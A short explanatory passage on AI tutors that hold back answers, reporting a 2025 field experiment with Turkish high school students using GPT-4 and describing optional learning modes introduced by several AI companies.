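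The best field evidence on assistants that hold back answers comes from an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, published in 2025, in which nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practiced math with or without GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chat version solved more practice problems, but on a later exam without AI they scored 17% worse than students who had practiced without GPT-4. A tutor version that gave hints designed with teachers but did not reveal the answer largely avoided that harm. The exam did not test whether students could spot a wrong answer from the assistant.

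OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all introduced learning modes in 2025 that guide students with questions and hints. These modes are optional, so students who would rather have the answer can ask for it in an ordinary chat.
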